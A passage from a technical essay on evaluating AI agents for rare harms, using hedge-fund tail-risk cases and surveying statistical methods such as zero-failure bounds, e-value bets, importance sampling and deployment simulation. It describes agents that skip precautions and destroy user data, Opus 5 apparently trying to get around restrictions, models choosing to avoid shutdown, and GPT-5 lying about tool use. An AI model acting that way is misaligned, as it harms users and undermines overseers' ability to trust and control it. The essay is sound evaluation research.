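The loss must usually fall outside the evaluation window, as it does for Oz in nine years out of ten.

Finally, the search must keep the highest scorer without asking how it earned its score, as most searches do.

When all four hold, the advantage of the risky candidates grows with the size of the search. Suppose a shortcut raises a candidate's expected score by d standard errors, and every candidate's noise follows the same bell curve. For a candidate that scores z standard errors above the ordinary average, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it takes the shortcut by

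e^(dz − d²/2)

This factor rises steeply with z, and the winner's z rises with the number of candidates, so even a small gain matters. For example, suppose 1% of candidates take a shortcut worth one standard error, about two percentage points on 500 tasks, and the developer discards one in ten of those because they do visible damage during the test. The winner then takes the shortcut in 3% of searches over ten candidates, 13% over a thousand and 45% over a million.

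A stricter correction for luck increases the share of passing candidates that take the shortcut. In the same example, about 6% of the candidates that did no damage and scored above 74% take the shortcut. Above 78%, the Bonferroni threshold for a thousand candidates, about a quarter do. Candidates that take the shortcut need somewhat less luck to score that high than ordinary candidates, so raising the threshold removes a larger share of the ordinary ones.

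### An agent that takes a shortcut

Now suppose that ten of the thousand candidates skip a precaution that the other 990 always take, such as confirming that a backup exists before overwriting a user's files. The time saved raises their true success rate from 70% to 78%. But in one of every 5,000 tasks, on average, there is no backup and the agent destroys the user's data.

The chance that a shortcut agent completes 500 tasks without destroying anything is (1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 90%.

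| | 990 ordinary agents | 10 shortcut agents |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 70% | 78% |
| Expected score of the best one | 76.6% | About 81% |
| Chance that one agent shows no data loss in 500 tasks | 100% | 90% |
| Expected data losses per million tasks | 0 | 200 |

About nine of the ten shortcut agents finish the test with clean records, and the best of them almost always outscores the luckiest ordinary agent. The success rates are the same as in the earlier example of ten good agents among 990 ordinary ones, so every method that found the good agents will also find these dangerous ones. A score of 81% is about 404 tasks, above the Bonferroni threshold of 390. The pass-or-fail version of the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.98 for the winner.

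A fresh test of 500 tasks corrects properly for luck but strengthens the case for the same agent, so the developer endorses the wrong one. The agent's score falls to around 78%, as expected without the luck, but it has a 99% chance of beating a 70% baseline at the 5% significance level. It also has a 90% chance of again showing no data loss.

In 5,000 tasks, a shortcut agent completes about 400 more than an ordinary one but destroys one user's data. It is the better agent only if losing that data is less bad than failing about 400 tasks.

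A single test will usually miss the harm even if the score includes a penalty for it. Suppose the developer counts each data loss as 1,000 failed tasks. The shortcut agents' true score is then 58%, well below that of the ordinary agents. In a test of 500 tasks, however, no loss occurs nine times out of ten, and the score is still about 78%. When a loss does occur, the penalty of 200 percentage points takes the score far below zero. The fresh test is unbiased, because its results average 58% over many repetitions, but the developer runs it only once. Detecting the harm reliably would take many thousands of tasks.

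The records of discarded candidates may provide better evidence of rare losses than the winner's record. Together, the ten shortcut agents attempt 5,000 tasks in the original test, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of them destroys data. If the developer simply discards that candidate, they will probably select another with the same shortcut. They can remove all ten by finding out why the data loss happened and checking which other candidates behave the same way.

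### Skewness and kurtosis before the loss

The deflated Sharpe ratio adjusts for skewness and kurtosis, but only as estimated from the observed returns. The record of Capital Decimation Partners shows how misleading those estimates can be. From January 1992 to July 1998, just before the first large loss, the fund's worst month was −2.8%. With a riskless rate of about 0.4% a month, its annual Sharpe ratio was above 3. The skewness of its returns was about +1.6, with the longer tail on the side of gains, and the kurtosis was about 6.

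Because the skewness was positive, the adjustment makes the standard error more than a third smaller than it would be for normally distributed returns. The deflated Sharpe ratio is therefore highest just before the crash. In July 1998 it would have been above 0.999 even if the fund had been the best of a million strategies whose Sharpe ratios differed only by luck.

The true Sharpe ratio of a strategy that sells crash protection may well be positive, since buyers tend to pay more for the protection than it pays out on average. In that case, a test that finds a positive Sharpe ratio is correct, but it does not measure the chance of losing everything.

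The warning is still absent after the losses of August and September 1998. Skewness over all 96 months is still about +0.3 because the fund's two best months came right after those losses. Oz's fund, a more extreme case, returns exactly 15.5% every year until it collapses, so before then its measured standard deviation is zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite. For pass-or-fail tasks, the success rate determines both measures, so they provide no further information about harm.

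Correlations between funds can also hide the risk of rare large losses. Lo considers funds whose returns are unrelated except for a shock that hits all of them together, with a probability of one in a thousand in each period. If the shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's own noise, two such funds have a correlation of 0.91 when the shock occurs, but only about 0.01 over all periods. An investor who divides money among several of them has much less protection than the records suggest. So does a developer who divides work among several agents to limit the damage, if all the agents take a shortcut that fails under the same rare condition, such as an outage of the backup service.

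### How far the analogy holds for agents

In finance, hidden exposure to rare large losses reliably earns money because investors pay a premium for protection against crashes. An agent receives no such premium for risking rare harms, such as deleting files, so it gains only if the risky behaviour itself makes tasks easier to complete.

The gain from a shortcut is also limited, because skipping a precaution can raise an agent's score only by as much as the precaution was lowering it, and no success rate can exceed 100%. Oz, by contrast, can choose any target return, because under the theorem a manager can sell as many options as the target requires.

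Many rare harms bring no gain at all. An agent might mishandle an unusual file format because of an error in its program that has no effect on other tasks. Other harms go with lower scores, as when a careless agent both fails more tasks and does more damage. The table shows how much this matters in a search over a thousand candidates, of which ten have the harmful behaviour and one in ten of those reveals it during the test:

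| Effect of the harmful behaviour on the success rate | Chance that the winner has it |
|---|---|
| Two points lower | 0.02% |
| None | 0.9% |
| Two points higher | 13% |
| Four points higher | About 60% |
| Eight points higher | Over 99% |

The selected policy is safer than a typical candidate if the harm is more common among low-scoring candidates, and about as risky if the harm is unrelated to the score. It is riskier only if the harm is more common among high-scoring candidates, which the developer has to establish for each kind of harm.

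Such a link is likely wherever precautions lower an agent's score. An agent with limited time or steps scores higher if it skips backups and checks. If the evaluator counts a task as failed when the agent stops to ask for approval, the search will favour agents that don't ask. An agent that gets around restrictions, as Anthropic found Opus 5 occasionally trying to do, may also score higher by completing tasks that a more compliant agent has to abandon.

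An evolutionary search can strengthen the effect, because the offspring of an agent that uses a shortcut will often inherit it. A shortcut that began in ten candidates could soon be in most of the population, including any agent that replaces the current leader.

Hidden risks can be easier to spot in agents than in funds. The shortcut agent skips its check in every task where the check is due, even though the damage happens only once in 5,000. Someone reading a few dozen transcripts could therefore notice the missing step, if they knew that it mattered. But full access to the individual actions may not be enough. Each trade in Lo's second fund looked reasonable, and the risk came only from the pattern as a whole.

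A developer can also measure the incentive to skip the check before any data is lost. If restoring the check lowers the agent's success rate on 500 tasks from 78% to about 70%, then the search strongly favored agents that skip it. A drop of that size is easy to detect in 500 tasks, although the data loss usually is not.

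## Tests of skill that allow for losses not yet seen

The deflated Sharpe ratio rated Capital Decimation Partners most highly just before its first large loss, because it used only the returns seen so far. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) proposes a test that remains valid whatever losses a fund may be hiding. Alpha is the return a manager adds beyond what exposure to the market would have earned. The compound alpha test uses only the factor by which the fund has multiplied its investors' money, relative to a benchmark.

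### Growing twentyfold

Suppose an investor puts one unit into a fund, with money measured relative to the benchmark. If the manager has no skill, the expected value of the investment at any later date is at most one. The investment can't be worth less than zero, so if it has probability q of reaching 20, its expected value is at least 20q. So q is at most 1/20, which is a case of Markov's inequality. An investor who credits managers with skill only when their relative wealth reaches 20 will therefore be wrong about an unskilled manager at most 5% of the time. For a significance level p, the threshold is 1/p.

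The argument does not require returns to be independent or to follow a bell curve. It allows for a crash that has not happened yet because the expected value already includes it.

The threshold cannot be lower without further assumptions. By the mimicry theorem, a manager with no skill can reach a relative wealth of 20 with a probability of exactly 1/20. This limits every test based on returns alone. If a test accepted a record in which the fund beat its benchmark every year and grew tenfold relative to it, an unskilled manager could aim for that record and would achieve it one time in ten.

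To apply the test, the researcher subtracts the riskless rate from each month's return, then subtracts the part of the return that came from moving with the market. An adjusted return could in principle be worse than −100%, which would make wealth negative and invalidate Markov's inequality, so the researcher also deducts the cost of options that rule this out. The researcher then compounds the remaining returns.

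Foster and colleagues compared the results with those of an ordinary t-test for three investments. Berkshire Hathaway is a company known for its long record of high returns. TEAM is a fund that shifts money between cash and shares by a published rule. The Piggyback Fund is a made-up fund that holds the S&P 500 and takes an options position every six months. The position multiplies the fund's value by 1.02 with probability 1/1.02 and otherwise reduces it to zero.

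| Investment | p-value, t-test | p-value, compound alpha test |
|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway | 0.00005 | 0.013 |
| TEAM | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Piggyback Fund | Below 0.00001 | 0.14 |

The t-test ranks the fabricated fund first. The fund's compound alpha p-value is 0.14, which corresponds to about 99 successful boosts and equals the probability of surviving that many. A less obvious version of the fund gains about 0.33% a month, plus some random noise that makes its returns look normally distributed. After 25 years, its apparent alpha of about 4% a year would be very highly significant in a t-test, but its compound alpha p-value would be 0.37.

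For Capital Decimation Partners, a simple comparison with the S&P 500 is enough. Over eight years, the fund multiplied its investors' money by 28 while the index grew by a factor of 4.7, so the fund's relative wealth was about six and its p-value was 0.17.

### The price of making no assumptions

A factor of 20 is hard for an honest manager to reach. The table shows how long a fund takes to reach it if the fund beats its benchmark by the same percentage every year. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for choosing the best of 1,000 funds, which raises the threshold to 20,000.

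| Excess growth per year | Years to reach 20 | Years to reach 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61 | 203 |
| 10% | 31 | 104 |
| 20% | 16 | 54 |

Failing the test is therefore very weak evidence against a manager. A manager who beats the market by 5% a year will have a relative wealth of only 1.6 after a decade.

Leverage can shorten the wait. Foster and colleagues calculated the returns from borrowing to hold more Berkshire shares from 1976 to 2010. An investment split equally among five levels of leverage, from one to five times, would have grown 1,057-fold after the cost of the protective options, for a p-value of 0.00095. If returns are lognormal and the researcher picks the best level of leverage, the test's chance of detecting skill at the 0.001 level is at most about 25 percentage points below that of the t-test. This method can't be used for the Piggyback Fund, because its returns can't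 be insured.

Foster and colleagues picked Berkshire for its outstanding record, but it fails the test after correction for the number of candidates. If it is the best of 500 stocks, the corrected p-value is 0.475.

### E-values and continuous monitoring

Relative wealth is an example of an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains e-values through a betting game. A statistician starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if it were true. A large fortune is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a small one is not necessarily evidence for it, because the statistician may have bet too cautiously.

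Evaluators can multiply e-values from successive experiments, provided each e-value is valid given the earlier results. If one evaluator turns one dollar into five by betting against the null hypothesis, and a second does the same on new data, the combined e-value is 25, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

E-values can also be averaged, even when they are correlated. The average relative wealth of a thousand funds is an e-value for the hypothesis that none of the managers has skill. It reaches 20 whenever the best fund reaches 20,000, and sometimes sooner. Unlike Bonferroni, the average doesn't show which manager is skilled.

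An ordinary p-value is valid only if the researcher decides in advance when to stop collecting data. Someone who keeps checking the results will eventually find a significant one by luck. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

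Wealth in a betting game avoids this problem. By Ville's maximal inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game goes on. For example, a gambler who quits on first reaching 20 is using a legitimate strategy, so their expected wealth is still at most one, and Markov's inequality again limits the probability of reaching 20 to 5%. The condition is stricter than for a single test at the end, because expected wealth must not grow at any step, given everything that has happened so far.

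*A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (Foster and Young, 2012) uses this inequality to test funds. It assumes only that an unskilled manager's expected excess return is zero in every period, whatever happened in earlier periods. An investor can then check the fund every day and stop as soon as its relative wealth reaches the threshold.

The compound alpha test does not allow this, because it adjusts for the market using the whole record. Foster and colleagues describe a fund that doubles its exposure to the market from 1926 to mid-1968, then bets against the market with the same leverage until 2010. Over the full period, its correlation with the market is about zero, so the adjustment removes nothing. Yet by mid-1968 the fund has grown 226-fold, only because the market rose. Applied to that growth, the maximal inequality would give a manager with no skill a p-value of 0.0044. The test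 therefore has to use the fund's final value, after the second half has undone the gains.

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who commits to a fixed horizon can sometimes use a threshold below 1/α. How far below depends on how wealth behaves under the null hypothesis. At α = 0.05, the threshold must stay at 20 if managers may be aiming for exactly that wealth, because managers without skill who aim for it reach it exactly 5% of the time.

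### A score that penalises large losses

An investor may want to rank funds instead of testing them. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, designed a score for this purpose:

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[ (1/T) Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1−ρ) ]

Here rₜ is the fund's return in period t, fₜ is the riskless return, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The parameter ρ measures the investor's aversion to risk and is usually between 2 and 4. The result is the annual return above the riskless rate that, if earned without risk, the investor would find as attractive as the fund's record.

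When ρ is 3, the formula raises each period's relative growth to the power −2. A period in which the fund matches the riskless rate contributes 1 to the sum, a 50% loss contributes 4, and a 90% loss contributes 100. The factor in front is negative, so large contributions lower the score, and a total loss makes it minus infinity.

The penalty is small for milder risks. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, calculated it for a fund with a monthly volatility of 6% and ρ equal to 3. Lowering the skewness by one unit increased the deduction for risk by about 3%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points of return a year. The penalty rises steeply with volatility and risk aversion.

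A measure is "manipulation-proof" if a manager with no special information cannot raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes tricks that fail against such a measure, such as spreading a loss over several reports or moving to riskless assets after a lucky start. But an investor sees one record, not the expected score. Oz's fund, which returns 15.5% a year when bonds yield 4%, scores 10.5% for as long as it survives. One collapse in ten years would lower the score to about −200%, but the chance of ten years without a collapse is 35%.

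Capital Decimation Partners would also score well, at roughly 33% a year on its figures for 1992 to 1999, compared with 13% for the S&P 500. The score penalises the fund for its two bad months in 1998 but not for the crash that would have ruined it.

A related statistic, the doubt ratio, can raise suspicion before any loss. It is roughly one plus twice the average excess return divided by the variance of those returns, so it is extremely high when returns are too smooth. Rácz reports that an earlier study found ratios significantly above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and that other statistical methods also flagged 27 of the 34. Oz's perfectly steady returns would have an infinite doubt ratio, but Capital Decimation Partners' ratio is only about 20, close to the S&P 500's.

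Evidence about a loss that a fund has not yet suffered has to come from outside its track record. *The StressVaR* (2009) estimates how a fund responds to market factors with long histories, then calculates how it would have fared in crises that predate it. This works only if the fund's recent returns reveal its exposure to those factors.

### A running bet on an agent

An agent's score can't simply replace a fund's wealth in these tests, because a dangerous shortcut can raise the agent's expected score, while an unskilled manager's expected relative wealth stays at one. The evaluator has to construct a bet whose expected profit is zero or less if the agent is dangerous.

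Suppose the null hypothesis is that the agent does harm in at least a fraction h of tasks. The evaluator starts with one imaginary dollar and, before each task, bets all the money that the task will be harmless. A harmless task multiplies the money by 1/(1 − h), and a harmful one leaves nothing. If the true rate of harm is q, the expected factor is (1 − q)/(1 − h), which is at most one when q is at least h. After n harmless tasks, the evaluator has (1 − h)⁻ⁿ dollars, and can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level once this reaches $20.

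This takes 299 harmless tasks if h is 1% and 14,978 if h is one in 5,000, the rate at which the shortcut agents destroy data. With h at one in 5,000, 500 harmless tasks turn one dollar into only $1.11. That is the reciprocal of 90%, the chance that a shortcut agent destroys no data in 500 tasks.

This all-or-nothing bet is an invented simplification. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a bet that cannot lose all the money, which is multiplied by 1 + κ(h − r) after each output. The measured harm r is between 0 and 1, and the stake κ is at most one half and chosen before seeing the result. Another option is a likelihood ratio, which bets on a particular rate of harm below the limit. The table compares the three bets for a limit of 1%.

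| Bet | Factor after a harmless task | Factor after a harmful task | Harmless tasks needed to reach $20 | Extra tasks needed per harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 1.0101 | 0 | 299 | Cannot recover |
| Stake of one half | 1.0050 | 0.505 | 601 | 137 |
| Likelihood ratio for a rate of 0.2% | 1.0081 | 0.20 | 373 | 200 |

The evaluator must choose the bet in advance, but can check the balance after every task and extend the test for as long as they like. If the agent was selected as the best of a thousand and the bets are placed on the same tasks used to select it, the threshold rises to $20,000, and the all-or-nothing bet needs 986 harmless tasks to reach it instead of 299. The threshold does not rise if the evaluator bets only on tasks that played no part in the selection.

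The conclusion assumes that the tasks are a random sample of those the agent will face in use, and that the agent behaves the same way in both settings. Otherwise, reaching $20 shows only that harm was rare during the test. The evaluator must also recognise each harm before settling the bet, because a fault that does damage a year later would count as a win.

The bet also limits only how often harm occurs, without accounting for its severity. Suppose again that one data loss is as bad as 1,000 failed tasks. After 500 harmless tasks, the all-or-nothing bet limits the rate of data loss to 0.6%, which allows an expected loss per task as bad as six failed tasks. Showing that the expected loss is smaller than the shortcut's gain of eight percentage points would take about 37,000 harmless tasks.

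Developers often fix the failures they find, so they may care more about those they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the running bet to this problem. The evaluator loses money only when a task reveals a new kind of failure. A failure can count as already seen if the fixes made so far would deal with it.

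New kinds of failure are common at the start of testing and would wipe out most of an early bet. Li and colleagues therefore divide the initial money among bets that begin at different times. This is valid because the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as the list of known ones grows. If that chance is above the limit now, it was above the limit at every earlier task, so every bet was unfavourable. However, an all-or-nothing bet that receives 1% of the money has to grow 2,000-fold, which takes about two and a half times as many harmless tasks as it would with all the money.

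On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than the Good-Turing estimator, a standard way to estimate the chance of encountering something new. The basic version assumes that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks in actual use and that the evaluator labels every failure correctly. Extensions allow for a known difference between the two distributions and for a cheaper, imperfect judge, if the evaluator checks some of the labels.

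## Estimating harms too rare to appear in an evaluation

An evaluator can also run the arithmetic of the all-or-nothing bet backwards, starting from a finished test and working out the highest rate of harm that fits it. If an agent does harm in a fraction q of tasks, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without harm is (1 − q)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

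q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent tasks without doing harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on its harm rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely. The 3 comes from rounding −ln 0.05. After 500 clean tasks the bound is 0.6%, so an agent that does harm once in every 170 tasks could still have produced the record.

Supporting an upper limit of one harm in 5,000 tasks with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 tasks with no harm. A test of that size also has a 95% chance of showing at least one harm if the true rate is one in 5,000. If one harm does appear, the test must include about 23,700 tasks to support the same limit.

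### An agent picked for its clean record

The bound of 0.6% assumes that the developer chose the agent before seeing its record. Of the thousand candidates that each do harm in 1% of tasks, about seven will have clean records, and a developer who picks one of them will report a bound below the true rate.

A simultaneous bound holds for all the candidates at once, so it also holds for whichever one the developer picks. The Bonferroni correction gives one by dividing the 5% among the thousand candidates:

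q = 1 − (0.05/1,000)^(1/500) ≈ 2.0%

If every candidate did harm in 2% of tasks, there would be about a 4% chance that any of them would complete the evaluation without doing harm. This 2% bound is a little over three times as high as the bound for a single agent. To lower it to one in 5,000, the developer would need about 49,500 tasks without harm, instead of the 15,000 needed for a single agent. The single-agent bound applies if the developer tests only the chosen agent on fresh tasks, or if the developer picked the agent for its coding score and the harm is unrelated to that score.

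In every version of the formula, n is the number of independent tasks drawn from those the agent will face, but published results often count something else. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers have reported. The OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Five hundred attempts at one task give an upper bound on the rate of harm for that task only. A 0% reported without a denominator may be a small nonzero rate that the developer rounded down.

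Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean record by how much it should change an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a model gives harmful responses at either a certain rate or half that rate, and it answers 520 test prompts without harm. If the higher rate is 1%, the clean record divides the odds that the model has the higher rate by about 14. If the higher rate is one in 1,000, it divides those odds by only about 1.3.

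More prompts would help, but a test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones would help faster. Kaur imagines a procedure that elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to elicit harm from a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at the rate of one in 1,000. A procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind a model is, even if its success rate is high. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get more information from each test than a pass or a fail.

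### Forecasting from near-failures

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a request safely once and harmfully on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it picked words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

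Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences to predict failures that a test has not shown. They call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among the many queries that a model will meet in use:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
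2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share S of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. For n queries in use, set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The upper tails of many distributions come to resemble that of the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S is very nearly a straight line. A straight line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

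For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the tenth highest is one in a billion. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 20.7, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries should multiply the worst query's −ln p by two thirds. After two such increases, to 100,000 queries, the worst should have a −ln p of about 6.1, or a probability of about one in 460, which is far higher than that of any test query.

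Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes and models. Some errors were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, underestimating the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

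They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on questions where no instruction in the test made the misaligned choice the more likely one. Developers most need forecasts for these questions.

The forecast is for the worst of many queries because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 0.15%.

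The method assumes that future failures come from the far end of the same distribution as the near-failures in the test. A harm with a separate cause breaks this assumption. Suppose an agent behaves well except when a file contains a certain phrase, which happens in one task in 10,000. A test of 900 tasks has a 91% chance of never including the phrase. In that case, the ten highest scores come from tasks that have nothing to do with it, and the forecast for 90,000 tasks leaves out the nine or so in which the agent will do harm.

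### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling takes a different approach. The evaluator studies a version of the model that fails often, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x, q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(x) equal 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Then

P(harm) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

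The evaluator samples answers from the altered model, gives each harmful one the weight p(x)/q(x), and averages over all the samples. Suppose the real model does harm once in 10,000 answers and the altered one does harm half the time. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. If the evaluator had sampled 500 answers from the real model, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harm.

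Angell and colleagues build the altered model by taking the average difference between the real model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding it while the model writes. They blend this steered model with the original to keep the weights from varying too much. On five open models, the method used a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as direct sampling to reach matching estimates. The direct estimates used 10,000 answers per request, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those answers was harmful. It therefore did not check estimates far below one in 10,000, including the five in a trillion for Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and a reliable judge of harm, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers.

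The altered model must be able to give every harmful answer that the real one can, and in practice it must do so fairly often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls failure to do this under-coverage. Suppose the real model does two kinds of harm, each once in 10,000 answers, and steering makes the first kind common but leaves the second at one in a million. An evaluator who takes 1,000 samples has a 99.9% chance of never seeing the second kind, in which case the estimate is about half the true figure. In the remaining one run in a thousand, a single answer with a weight of 100 pushes the estimate to about 10%. The estimates average out to the true figure over many runs, but nearly every run gives one that is far too low. Steering is likely to leave a harm rare if that harm has a separate cause. For example, steering a model to stop refusing requests need not make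 it careless with files.

The same method works on inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that a small set of inputs causes a disproportionate share of the errors in arithmetic problems with varying numbers. Its method learns to sample from that set, but still has to find the inputs that fail. Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of research with that difficulty in mind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often very small language models would produce a particular word, or piece of a word, immediately after a random string of text. They used over four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 samples.

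Searching for inputs that fail worked best overall, but Wu and Hilton were more interested in activation extrapolation, which does not need to find a failing input. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 records yield over four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the rare word. The method assumes that the uncorrelated parts are also independent.

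Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that input searches often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events, while recombining activations tends to overestimate. Their own method was less biased in most tests. But the method that tended to overestimate scored better where underestimates are much more harmful than overestimates, as they are when the event is a disaster.

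### Climbing toward the rare event

Parulekar and Liu's method belongs to a family that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Engineers call one version subset simulation. Let F₁, F₂, …, F_m be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with F_m the event of interest. Then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_m−1)

Three steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a thousand, and an evaluator can estimate one in ten from a modest sample. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to prompts with a method called RARETRAP:

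1. Draw 1,000 random points and turn each into a prompt of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), using a second model's numerical map of its vocabulary.
2. Give the prompts to the model under test, score the severity of its answers, and find the threshold that the top tenth reach.
3. Starting from those 100 prompts, make small random changes, rejecting any that bring the severity back below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
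4. Raise the threshold in the same way until the event of interest is common enough to count.

The test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, ran on for 20,000 tokens or more. The successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about 335 of the last 1,000 prompts led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers. Direct sampling of the same number would be expected to find about one case.

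Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, RARETRAP does not need access to the model's weights. In four comparisons, its average estimates agreed with those from direct sampling, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

The estimates depend heavily on the prompts. Qwen3.8-27B's estimated probability of degenerate repetition was 5% with prompts from one vocabulary map and 0.09% with prompts from another. Eshra and colleagues say the results can be used to compare models on a common set of prompts, but not to predict how often a behavior will occur in use.

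The climb also requires a scale of severity on which mild cases lead to severe ones. Length is such a scale, because an answer must pass 8,000 tokens to reach 20,000. Deleting a customer's database has no obvious halfway point, so the evaluator would have to invent a scale, such as the number of files changed outside the agent's working folder. If the worst harm has a cause unrelated to the milder cases, the prompts kept in each round are no closer to causing it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations as the scale, and repeatedly moves sampling to half-written answers that look more likely to end in harm.

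### Replaying real conversations

None of these methods estimates how often real users would trigger the harm. OpenAI's deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), starts from what users have already typed. The developer takes recent conversations with the current model, removes an answer and everything after it, and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then measure how often the new answers contain misbehavior, and that rate is the forecast. After release, the same graders check real conversations.

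The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows five of the 20 categories. Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
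|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts and notes that tail errors can be roughly ten times larger. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 are consistent with this, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 over the 20 categories. The largest error is a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, and the next largest is 3.5.

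The simulation's median error of 1.5 is about the same as the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 on the same categories. The simulation also did not beat that assumption on the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. But it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. In the comparable cases from all the releases, it predicted the direction of such changes 12 times out of 13, while OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts did so seven times.

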